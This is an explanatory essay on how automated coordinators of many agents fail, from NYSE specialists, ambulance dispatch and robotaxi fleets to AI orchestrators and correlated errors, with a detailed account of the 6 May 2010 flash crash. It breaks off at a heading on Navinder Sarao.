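# Failures when automated systems replace human coordinators of many agents

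## What did human coordinators do, and what has replaced them?

Stock markets, road networks, taxi fleets and ambulance services all involve many parties acting at the same time, who have to be kept from getting in each other's way. For most of the twentieth century, people such as traders on exchange floors, dispatchers at radios and police officers at junctions did this work. Programs now do much of it. They are faster than the people they replaced, and one program can cover a whole city or market, but their failures can also be large. Share prices have collapsed and recovered within minutes, and whole fleets of driverless taxis have stopped at once. Similar questions now come up inside AI systems, where one model may direct the work of many others.

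An *agent* is anyone or anything that acts on its own account or on instructions, such as a driver, a trading program, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi), or an AI model that can use tools like a web browser. A *coordinator* is the person or system that tells many agents what to do, or sends the signal they all act on. A fleet can usually cope with occasional, independent breakdowns. It is harder to cope with a *correlated failure*, in which several agents fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, two ambulances that each break down independently one day in a hundred should both be off the road about one day in ten thousand. If both are out twice a year, the likely explanation is a *common cause*, a single fault or event that makes many agents fail, such as a failed server or a wrong map that every crew relies on.

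### The specialist

Until 2008 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each listed stock to one trader, the specialist, who ran the auction in it. The exchange compared the job to air traffic control (CNN Money, *The role of specialists at the NYSE*, 2001). *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), an order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes two main duties. Specialists had to pair customers' buy and sell orders with each other whenever they could, and keep their own firm out of the trade. When one side outnumbered the other, they had to trade with the firm's money. In that role the specialist was a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade at once. Market makers supply liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

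*Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes the work, drawing on visits to the floor that began in 2003. A former specialist acted out what he did when several brokers arrived together, each wanting to sell 200,000 shares. He told everybody to calm down and asked each broker what he had to do. He let them sell a hundred shares at $20, showed them that the next bid was $19, and asked whether they wanted to sell another hundred at that price. Meanwhile he looked for buyers. Slowing the sale made it more likely that the sellers would find a buyer, because one who was not there at that moment might turn up a few minutes later.

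The specialist could also spread orders out before they arrived. Beunza and Millo watched a broker describe a large buy order to the specialist without yet submitting it. The specialist answered that things looked "a little heavy", meaning that many other buyers were already waiting and the broker might do better to come back later.

Specialists could also pause trading formally with a "gap quote", which the exchange explained in a proposed rule change, published as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008). When orders on one side exceeded the other by at least 10,000 shares or $200,000, a specialist could publish a quote that suspended automatic trading in the stock and showed everyone that one side was short of orders. The aim was to attract traders to that side before the price moved too far.

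### The dispatcher

An ambulance dispatcher decides which vehicle goes to each call. For *The Interactional Affordances of Technology*, Martin, Bowers and Wastell spent about 40 person-days in 1996 in the control room of a British ambulance service that covered 2.5 million people with 30 to 70 ambulances at a time. A computer suggested the nearest free ambulance. Dispatchers often accepted the suggestion, but the researchers thought it would be negligent to do so without checking further.

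Sending the nearest vehicle might leave a district with no ambulance close enough to meet its target times. The crew might be near the end of a shift, overdue for a meal, or just back from a harrowing accident. The computer measured distance in a straight line, so the ambulance it flagged could be on the wrong side of a motorway or behind road works. Dispatchers also parked ambulances on standby between stations so that one vehicle could cover two areas.

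Much of the checking happened between people. Supervisors sat behind the dispatchers, watched their screens and took over calls when the load grew. When one crew could not find a way to a road accident, two other dispatchers and a supervisor worked out the route using a street atlas. Crews could also answer back over the radio, where most of the voice traffic consisted of discussions such as whether a meal break could wait. Dispatchers learned things from these discussions that no vehicle database held.

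Martin and colleagues doubted that a program could make these decisions alone. They argued that the list of things to consider seemed endless, and that people settled how much each one mattered by talking to each other. Their inference is reasonable, but it rests on one control room that mostly worked well, and they did not test a program against the dispatchers. People still do the job in some places. In ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Behind the scenes*, a dispatcher in Canberra describes weighing crews' hours and clinical skills against whatever else may be happening in the city, while a computer supplies locations and availability. Taxi dispatchers once did a simpler version of this work by radio.

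### The officer at the junction

The California Highway Patrol's *Directing Traffic at Intersections* (2019) instructs officers to hold cars on a side street until a group has formed, then stop the main street and let the group through. In moderate traffic, nobody should wait more than a minute. Turns should get longer as traffic gets heavier, because time is lost whenever one stream stops and the other starts. No car may enter the junction unless there is room for it to leave. Officers therefore have to watch the exits as well as the approaches, and if cars start to back up, they should immediately look for the cause, which may be a double-parked van a block away. A signal on a plain timer turns green even when the street beyond is full.

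It is uncertain how much better police officers direct traffic than signals do. Parr and Wolshon (2015), in *Manual Traffic Control for Planned Special Events and Emergencies*, note that people had long assumed the benefit without measuring it systematically. They filmed police directing traffic at special events in Baton Rouge and Miami Gardens and fitted a statistical model to the officers' second-by-second choices. Officers in both places behaved similarly, giving more time to the busier direction and trying not to waste it on gaps in traffic. Mahalel, Shiftan and Gur (1991) had earlier compared an officer with a signal that adjusts to traffic. They found that the officer got more cars through a congested junction, mainly because officers switched the right of way between directions less often.

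Some of what human coordinators did can be programmed. An engineer can set a longer signal cycle, and Parr and Wolshon ran their model of the officers as a signal controller in a traffic simulation. Pauses can be programmed too. According to the SEC notice, by 2008 the NYSE was using preset price points as "speed bumps", which briefly turned off automatic trading in a stock so that people could add orders. Holding ambulances in reserve is partly arithmetic. The broker's conversation with the specialist and the officer's discovery of the van seem much harder to specify in advance. In both cases the coordinator noticed that the available information was incomplete or wrong, and went looking for information that was not in the data.

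### Why programs replaced them

The specialist's discretion also let him cheat. When one customer wanted to sell at a price another was willing to pay, the specialist was supposed to pair them. He could instead buy from the seller for his own firm, sell to the buyer at a slightly higher price, and keep the difference. The SEC found that various specialists at all seven of the exchange's specialist firms repeatedly did this or something close to it between 1999 and 2003, costing customers more than $158 million. The exchange had software to catch one form of the abuse, but for years it ignored cases in which the customer's order had been visible for less than 60 to 90 seconds, and it missed most instances of it.

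Human coordination was slow as well. Around 1990, London's ambulance service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. A call-taker wrote each emergency on a paper form and looked up the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who passed it to an allocator for that part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes and radio reports, and a dispatcher telephoned the station or had a radio operator call the crew. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) lists problems with this process: incomplete addresses took time to trace, instructions queued at busy hours, and staff had to rely on memory to spot two calls about the same accident.

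Managers at the London Ambulance Service wanted a program that would automatically propose an ambulance for most calls, leaving only the most complex ones to a human allocator. They hoped to get a vehicle moving in under a minute in simple cases. Dispatch broke down within two days of the full launch in October 1992, and the service went back to paper in November. The inquiry still recommended another attempt, and everyone it heard from agreed that the paper system was inefficient.

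An officer at a junction can see only that junction and perhaps the next, and a city cannot afford to put an officer at every junction all day.

Floor traders and specialists owned and governed the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes them as favouring new technology so long as it left existing arrangements alone. Then a 2005 federal regulation required exchanges to answer an incoming order within a second, starting in 2007. A floor auction could take up to 30 seconds, Beunza and Millo report, so the exchange had to let a program match most orders. Its first system was still much slower than those of its electronic rivals, and the exchange's share of trading fell from a peak of 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009.

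The evidence on whether trading improved is mixed. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, studied that first attempt, which cut the time to carry out an ordinary order from 10 seconds to less than one. Prices took in new information more efficiently, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made immediate trades more expensive. Beunza and Millo cite other research in which automation made trading cheaper.

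The matching program did not take over the specialist's duty to steady prices. Fast trading firms increasingly supplied the liquidity, and Beunza and Millo point out that these firms were not obliged, as specialists had been, to keep prices moving smoothly. NYSE did keep some people, replacing specialists with "designated market makers", who must quote prices but no longer see incoming orders before everyone else. It still presents the judgment of these market makers and its floor brokers as an advantage over purely electronic markets.

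### Three arrangements

These replacements produced more than one kind of system, and mistaking one kind for another can easily lead to the wrong lesson.

In fleet dispatch, one system assigns the jobs. The London program was meant to choose an ambulance and send it, and a robotaxi company's software does the same with its cars. Ambulance crews and robotaxis may have some control over how they carry out a job, but not over which job they get.

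With a routing app, many agents follow one signal. The app recommends a road to thousands of drivers, any of whom may ignore it. A posted price works similarly. When a ride-hailing company raises fares in one district, drivers who see the higher fare may all head there, although nobody has told them to.

In electronic market-making, each firm's program posts prices and reacts to the others, and nobody is in charge. The exchange matches their orders under fixed rules but does not tell anyone what to trade. The US stock market worked largely like this on 6 May 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged in what became known as the flash crash.

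Real systems can mix these. A ride-hailing company both posts prices and assigns rides. The old specialist set the pace of trading but could not order anyone to buy.

When the London Ambulance Service automated, a program took over the allocator's job and crews still had a coordinator, but when share trading automated, most of it moved to a setting that had none. Comparing the old trading floor with electronic markets therefore captures both the switch from people to programs and the loss of anyone responsible for keeping order. Market crashes can show how quickly programs amplify each other's reactions, which is relevant to any fleet whose agents react to one another. They are little help in predicting what a fleet does when its dispatcher sends a wrong order or stops sending orders. Ambulance failures and stoppages of entire robotaxi fleets are closer evidence for that.

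### Orchestrators and worker agents

In AI systems, an *orchestrator* now acts as the dispatcher. It is an AI model that splits a task, gives the parts to other AI agents, called *worker agents*, and combines their results. Asked to compare the safety records of fifty airlines, an orchestrator might start fifty workers, assign one airline to each, and put their findings into one table. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start another worker, which agent to give a task to, how the agents should communicate, how to combine their answers, and when to stop.

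The number of workers one AI system can direct has grown quickly. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could direct up to 100 workers through 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, raised that to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. These systems work mostly like the dispatcher, with one system giving orders, so a mistaken instruction from the orchestrator can mislead every worker that receives it. Whether an orchestrator can also slow things down when something looks wrong, as the specialist did, depends partly on how developers train it. Zhang had collected 84 works on multi-agent AI and related subjects by May 2026, and none described an explicit method for training the decision to stop.

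## Why do agents under one coordinator fail together?

A fleet can stop even though every vehicle works as designed. The vehicles may all have received the same wrong information or depend on one server that has gone down. They may all need help at once, or all take the same road when they should have spread out. Adding more agents often does little to reduce these risks.

### Shared errors

Suppose a coordinator asks many agents to estimate how long a journey will take, and averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, overestimates tend to cancel underestimates, and the average gets more accurate as agents are added. But if the agents all rely on the same faulty traffic sensor, they share part of their error, and averaging does not remove it.

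Statisticians measure the size of such errors by their variance, which for estimates that are right on average is the mean of the squared errors. Write s² for the variance of one agent's error. Write r for the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For N agents, the variance of the average error is

(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

One way to understand the formula is to split each agent's error into a private part, with variance (1 − r)s², and a part that all agents share, with variance r·s². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by N and leaves the shared part alone. With s² = 1, the results are:

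| Number of agents | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if r = 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent agents if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 | 5.0 |

Even this modest correlation makes the variance for 1,000 agents about 200 times what it would be if they were independent. The last column uses a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, take from survey statistics. It treats N correlated agents as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/r, which here is five, however many agents there are.

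Ghanem and Al-Bander consider AI systems that check other AI systems. If all the checkers share a component that makes them miss the same 10% of faults, adding more checkers with that component can't bring the share of missed faults below 10%. A single checker built from different components might find some of those faults.

Different components do not guarantee independent errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. This can happen because some inputs are hard for everyone. Agents that share no code can also rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that vote, points out that different models will go wrong together if they all consult the same corrupted database.

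Whether similar behaviour does harm can depend largely on the information that agents share. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in a single asset, replacing traders who bought and sold at random with AI models. When the models received a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, the price stayed closer to the true value as the number of models increased. When every model was also given commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the price error grew with the share of AI traders. In a market made up entirely of AI models, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The models' trading was correlated in ways that the asset's value did not explain.

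### Common causes

Agents can also break down at the same time. When reliability engineers estimate how often equipment such as pumps and generators will fail, they can use the simple beta-factor model to account for simultaneous failures. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group. Beta is the fraction that affects the whole group.

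Suppose 100 robotaxis each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause, such as a bad software update (so beta is 0.1). The chance that all 100 fail together is then 0.1% a day, or about once in three years. If the failures were independent, that chance would be 0.01 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero.

The fleet loses an average of about one car a day with or without the shared cause, so the average does not show whether a shared cause exists. There is a roughly 70% chance that a year will pass without the shared failure, and a manager looking back on such a year could easily conclude that five spare cars were enough. Halving the failures that affect single cars would cut each car's daily risk from 1% to 0.55%, but the daily chance of losing the whole fleet would still be 0.1%.

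Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same model to AI systems. In their version, the shared cause can lie in the underlying AI model, the data used to train its behaviour, its tools, its safety filters or the computers it runs on.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure disables every component, which is often unrealistic. In a handbook for its risk analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced it with a more detailed model, in which some components can fail together while others keep working. The NRC still thinks the beta-factor model can be useful when there is little information about shared failures. Most fleets of AI agents lack this information.

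Planning depends on how many cars fail at once, which the correlation between pairs of cars does not determine. A fault that stops all 100 cars one day in 1,000 stops any given pair together equally often. A fault that stops a random half of the fleet one day in 250 stops a given pair together almost as often, because it hits both cars about a quarter of the time. A company facing the first fault has to prepare to lose the whole fleet, while a company facing the second has to prepare to lose 50 cars four times as often. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several models of a 30-component system, all with the same dependence between pairs. In its most stressed scenario, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranges from about 2 to 15, depending on the model.

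Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that when AI agents share an underlying model, a shared fault sets a minimum level of harm in the worst cases, however many agents there are. For a very large robotaxi fleet with the failure rates above, their method gives the average share of cars out of action on the worst 1% of days. If the cars failed independently, that share would be about 1%. With the shared cause, it is about 11%, because the entire fleet stops on one in ten of those days.

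Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to each other. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm half of the average harm among the others. One unit of initial harm then leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. Reactions of constant strength cannot create a fleet-wide risk by themselves, because small unrelated faults still average out in a large fleet. But agents may react more strongly under stress. If they pass on a fifth of the others' harm on calm days and four fifths on bad days, the same small faults cause 1.25 times their initial harm on calm days and five times on bad ones. Harm then rises and falls across the whole fleet at once, even though the agents share no faulty part. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so it is unclear how large these effects are in practice.

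### Queues for a shared resource

Agents under one coordinator sometimes fail together because too many of them need the same thing, even though nothing has broken. For example, robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff to answer requests from driverless cars when it is unclear how to proceed. If a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can give 120 answers an hour and all 20 can give 2,400.

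On an ordinary day, each car requests help once per hour of driving. The helpers receive about 800 requests an hour, a third of what they can handle, and cars almost never have to wait.

Then something confuses every car at once, and each needs help after every five minutes of driving. (Waymo's robotaxis built up a backlog of requests during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.) If help came immediately, the fleet would make about 8,700 requests an hour. The helpers can still answer only 2,400, so they need 20 minutes to answer every car once. Each car drives for five minutes and then stands still for about 15, nearly all of it waiting for a helper. At any moment about 200 cars are moving and 600 are stationary, some of them perhaps in the middle of the road.

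This kind of failure can happen with little warning. If requests doubled from one per hour of driving to one every half hour, the helpers would still keep up easily. If requests doubled again, to one every 15 minutes, each car would spend five minutes of every 20 standing still. The helpers fall behind once cars drive for less than about 19.5 minutes between requests. If cars requested help after every five minutes of driving, the company would need at least 73 helpers to keep up.

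How long cars wait depends on when requests arrive as well as how many there are. Eight hundred requests spread over an hour cause no trouble, but if they all arrive in the same minute, the last car waits almost 20 minutes. Requests rarely coincide when cars get confused for unrelated reasons, but they often do when cars run the same software and meet the same event.

The coordinator can be a bottleneck. If hundreds of worker agents send it their results at the same time and it has to read them one by one, most of the workers will have to wait for their next instruction.

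### Identical actions

Accurate information can also cause trouble if everyone responds to it in the same way. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes, a side street takes 10, and a routing app shows these times to 1,000 drivers. The times are correct for the first few drivers who turn off, but if the side street jams after 200 cars, they are wrong for everyone behind them. If the app then sends all the drivers back to the main road, traffic may swing back and forth between the two. Letting each driver choose the fastest route does not always help, because in some networks a new road then makes everyone's journey slower (Braess's paradox).

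More accurate measurements of current traffic would not prevent the jam, because different drivers need different instructions. Getting identical agents to act differently can be hard. Two robotaxis with the same software might meet on a road too narrow for both. If both are programmed to wait for the other car, neither moves, and if both are programmed to go first, they block each other. Something has to make them act differently, such as a rule that the first to arrive goes first, a random choice, or a coordinator.

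### What a coordinator can add

A coordinator that gives agents different instructions can achieve more than they would manage separately. How much more depends partly on whether the agents are free to ignore the instructions. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, analysed agents who follow advice only when doing so is in their own interest, an idea he introduced in 1974. One of his examples is a game with the payoffs below, which can be pictured as two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road.

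| | B slows down | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. If both drivers slow down, they can squeeze past each other. If only one slows down, that driver is worse off and the other saves a little time. If neither slows down, they crash.

Without a coordinator, the drivers could settle into a habit where A always keeps going and B always slows down. Neither would gain by changing alone, but B would get only 2. If both drivers behave the same way, the only stable arrangement is for each to slow down at random two thirds of the time. Each then gets 4⅔ on average, and they crash in one meeting out of nine.

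Suppose a coordinator picks at random among three equally likely plans: both drivers slow down, only A keeps going, or only B keeps going. It tells each driver only that driver's part.

A driver who hears "keep going" knows that the other driver has heard "slow down", and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "slow down" does not know which instruction the other has heard, and the two possibilities are equally likely. That driver gets 6 or 2 by slowing down, an average of 4, and 7 or 0 by keeping going, an average of 3.5. Each driver therefore does better by obeying, whichever instruction they hear. The drivers never crash, and each gets 5 on average.

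This is a correlated equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by ignoring the advice as long as the others follow it. The advice has to be private, because a driver who knew that both drivers had heard "slow down" would do better to keep going.

The coordinator can improve on this slightly by choosing "both slow down" half the time and each of the other plans a quarter of the time. Each driver then gets 5.25, for a total of 10.5. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), no other correlated equilibrium in the game has a higher total.

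But the improved plan leaves no room for error, because a driver who hears "slow down" can expect exactly 4⅔ from either choice. If the coordinator has misjudged the driver slightly, and keeping going past a driver who slows down is really worth 7.1, the driver does better by disobeying. Under the plan with three equal chances, the driver would still do better by obeying despite the same mistake, because slowing down would earn 4 on average and keeping going only 3.55.

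Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) study this trade-off in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, using the example of aircraft competing for landing sites. Their coordinator knows the agents' costs only roughly, so it gives advice that is worth following with a chosen level of confidence. A higher level makes disobedience rarer but rules out some more efficient plans. In their simulations, intermediate levels reduced the cost of coordination by up to 35%.

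A faulty coordinator can be much worse than none, because it becomes a common cause of failure for the agents that follow it. Suppose a fault makes it tell both drivers to keep going. Each assumes the other was told to slow down, so both obey and crash. Without a coordinator they would crash in one meeting out of nine, but now they crash every time until someone notices the fault.

People also do not reliably follow good advice. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of Aumann's 1974 paper and later work on the idea, describes a laboratory experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with a similar game. Participants followed about 75% of recommendations from a scheme that was worth obeying, and 53% from one that was not. The second figure probably overstates how many people trusted the bad advice, because with only two options,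 people who ignored it would often have matched it by chance.

Disobedience at that rate could wipe out the benefit of coordination. Suppose both drivers in the game above followed the plan with three equal chances but did the opposite of what they were told a quarter of the time. They would crash in about 15% of meetings, and each would get about 4.3 on average, less than the 4⅔ available without a coordinator.

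Agents that meet repeatedly can sometimes reach a correlated equilibrium without a coordinator. Forges and Ray mention one method, regret matching, in which agents shift towards actions that would have served them better in the past. Over time, the pattern of their choices approaches a correlated equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. For example, it is also a correlated equilibrium if A always keeps going and B always slows down.

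A company that owns a whole fleet does not have to give each car an incentive to follow its instructions. It can order both cars to slow down, for a total payoff of 12, which is more than any correlated equilibrium in this game can achieve. Its main problem is making sure its orders are correct. A human driver who hears "keep going" but sees another car approaching will probably brake anyway. A driverless car will do the same only if its designers have let its sensors overrule the coordinator.

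## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, CNNMoney (2010) reported. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. Their final report, in September 2010, traced the crash to a large automated sale that ran out of buyers.

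### The market where it started

The sale was of futures contracts called E-mini S&P 500s, which are in effect bets on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. For each point the index rises, the buyer of a contract gains $50 and the seller loses $50, so investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. In 2010 each contract represented a little over $50,000 of shares. E-minis trade only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). More money changes hands in them than in any other product based on a US share index, so share prices tend to follow the E-mini price closely.

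The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose traders have offered to buy 100 contracts at each of the prices 1,120, 1,119.75 and 1,119.50 points. Someone then sends a market order, an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price, to sell 250 contracts. It uses up the first two offers and half of the third, leaving the next seller a best price of 1,119.50. The price has fallen without any news about the companies in the index, and it will stay down until somebody makes new offers to buy.

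Market makers, mostly using programs, fill these gaps, but nobody in the E-mini market was obliged to. Market makers lose money if the price drops while they hold contracts, so they try to hold few and resell them quickly.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:00 p.m. New York time the Dow was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, the SEC's chairman later told Congress, and buyers were becoming scarcer.

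At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies it as Waddell & Reed, an old Kansas firm that had made similar trades for decades. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the September report, the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale had taken the company more than five hours, when people entered some of the orders by hand and the programs also took account of price and time.

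The program sold a fixed share of trading volume, so it sold faster when volume rose. Fast traders added to the volume each time they resold contracts they had bought from the program, often to each other. Selling a fixed share can seem cautious because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers.

The strength of this loop depends on how often traders resell each contract. If each contract the program sells leads to five more trades in the next minute, its sales and the resales make up 54% of all trading (six times 9%), and volume settles at about 2.2 times its level without them. With ten resales, volume would settle only at 100 times that level, and with eleven it would keep growing until the program had nothing left to sell. The real number of resales is uncertain, but a 2014 draft of a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reports that trading volume during the crash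 was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day. At the earlier volume, the same program would have needed more than two and a half hours to finish selling.

At first there were enough buyers among fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis in Chicago and sold the equivalent in New York, either as individual shares or as an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. These trades eased the selling pressure on the E-mini by passing it to the stock market.

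Then the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. The index lost about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Under the program's rule, the burst of trading still called for more selling.

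At that moment the Chicago exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The computer does this when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level) that could move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

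### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Market makers in shares often program their systems to stop trading after a sudden large price move, so staff can find out what is happening. On 6 May many of these systems paused at about the same time.

Firms told the regulators that their main concern was whether their data was reliable. Prices had moved so far that they might have been wrong, and a program that trades on wrong prices can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. Staff also had to check how much the firm had lost and whether it was close to its risk limits. Some firms then returned to the market with less attractive prices, some traded a few shares by hand, and others stayed out. Meanwhile, firms that normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings sent many of those orders to the exchanges, which increased the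 selling there.

Exchange rules required market makers to keep offering both to buy and to sell, but let them choose absurd prices. A market maker who did not want to trade could offer to buy at a penny and sell at $100,000. Traders call these placeholder prices stub quotes, and nobody expects to trade at them. But a market order takes the best price available, however bad. A stop-loss order set at $36 on a $40 share, for example, became a market order when the price fell to $36. If every serious buyer had left by then, the share could sell for a penny. On 6 May some shares did trade at a penny, and others at $100,000.

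About 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes, were short sales, in which someone sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A short seller who receives a penny for a share can gain at most a penny, so few of these sellers are likely to have chosen the price.

The CFTC and SEC found that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. Of the securities that fell by 60% or more, about 70% were exchange-traded funds (ETFs). To price an ETF, a market maker needs reliable prices for the shares it contains, and usually also trades those shares to limit its own risk. The regulators suspected that this had become too difficult.

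Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades, which numbered nearly 21,000 by PLANSPONSOR's count. The cut-off was based on the last price at or before 2:40, according to a letter to the SEC (IDC, 2010). If a share's last price was $40, a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood.

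Market makers had another reason to stay away, because an exchange might cancel their trades. A firm might buy a share for $15 and resell it for $30. If the exchange cancelled only the first trade, the firm would owe a share it no longer had and might have to pay $40 for one.

The SEC later banned stub quotes. Even market makers in shares without the new automatic trading halts had to quote within 30% of the best price, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*.

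### What trading records showed

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on who traded. It uses records of every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3–6 May, including the accounts on both sides, and covers more than 15,000 accounts.

They first looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. An account qualified if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, finished those days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its trading, and strayed little from that position during the day. Because they classified accounts using only those three days, an account stayed in the group even if it behaved differently on 6 May. They called the 16 most active accounts High Frequency Traders. Around 190 slower accounts in the group traded on an average day.

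The 16 fast accounts did 34% of the trading on 3–5 May and 29% on 6 May, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower group never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the two groups together were willing to hold. Other traders bought most of the difference, probably while selling shares in New York.

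Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price. As prices fell, this relationship differed significantly from that of the previous three days for the slower group, but barely changed for the fast group. The fast traders do not seem to have panicked. They held few contracts and sold them quickly, as they did on other days, and this usual pattern of trading was not enough to absorb the sale.

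Fast traders also tended to trade just before prices moved. On 3–5 May they accounted for 34% of purchases made by accepting the best available offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before that price rose. In the 2014 draft, the researchers concluded that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it in this way. The published paper draws no conclusion about cause and effect. One serious limitation is that the records contain only completed trades, so they don't show who cancelled offers to buy.

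The study is also not fully independent of the regulators' account, because Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC and the September report relied partly on an early version of the study.

### Did one seller cause it?

In the first 13 minutes, the mutual fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts, almost exactly the amount by which long-term investors' sales exceeded their purchases. Without the program, those sales and purchases would have roughly balanced, assuming every other long-term investor had traded the same way.

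Simulations also suggest that the speed of a sale can greatly affect prices. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, while one that sells 220,000 over five minutes lowers it by 9.2%. The second sale is less than twice as large but nearly four times as fast. Bargain hunters in the simulation buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price falls below its true value. They need a discount of $2.50 to absorb the first sale's 200 shares a second, and about $9.17 to absorb the second's 733. On a $100 share, those discounts nearly match the simulated falls. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018) found that whether a crash occurred depended critically on both the seller's maximum share of recent volume and the time between its orders.

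But after the pause, the program sold its other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as during the fall. The price was rising at the time, so selling pressure alone cannot explain the price. According to the preliminary report, this company and others had made hedging trades of similar size before. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the available price. Nanex, a market data company, therefore seems to have been wrong to argue that the program had never sent such orders.

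High-frequency trading may also have contributed to the crash. In the simulated market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes happened only when high-frequency traders were present. But Kyle (2014) argued in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that real high-frequency traders held too few contracts to cause or prevent the crash.

The crash probably happened because the sale overwhelmed a market already short of buyers, and because the volume rule made the sale much faster than it needed to be. A person watching the price, or a program with a price limit, might have stopped selling. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

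### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

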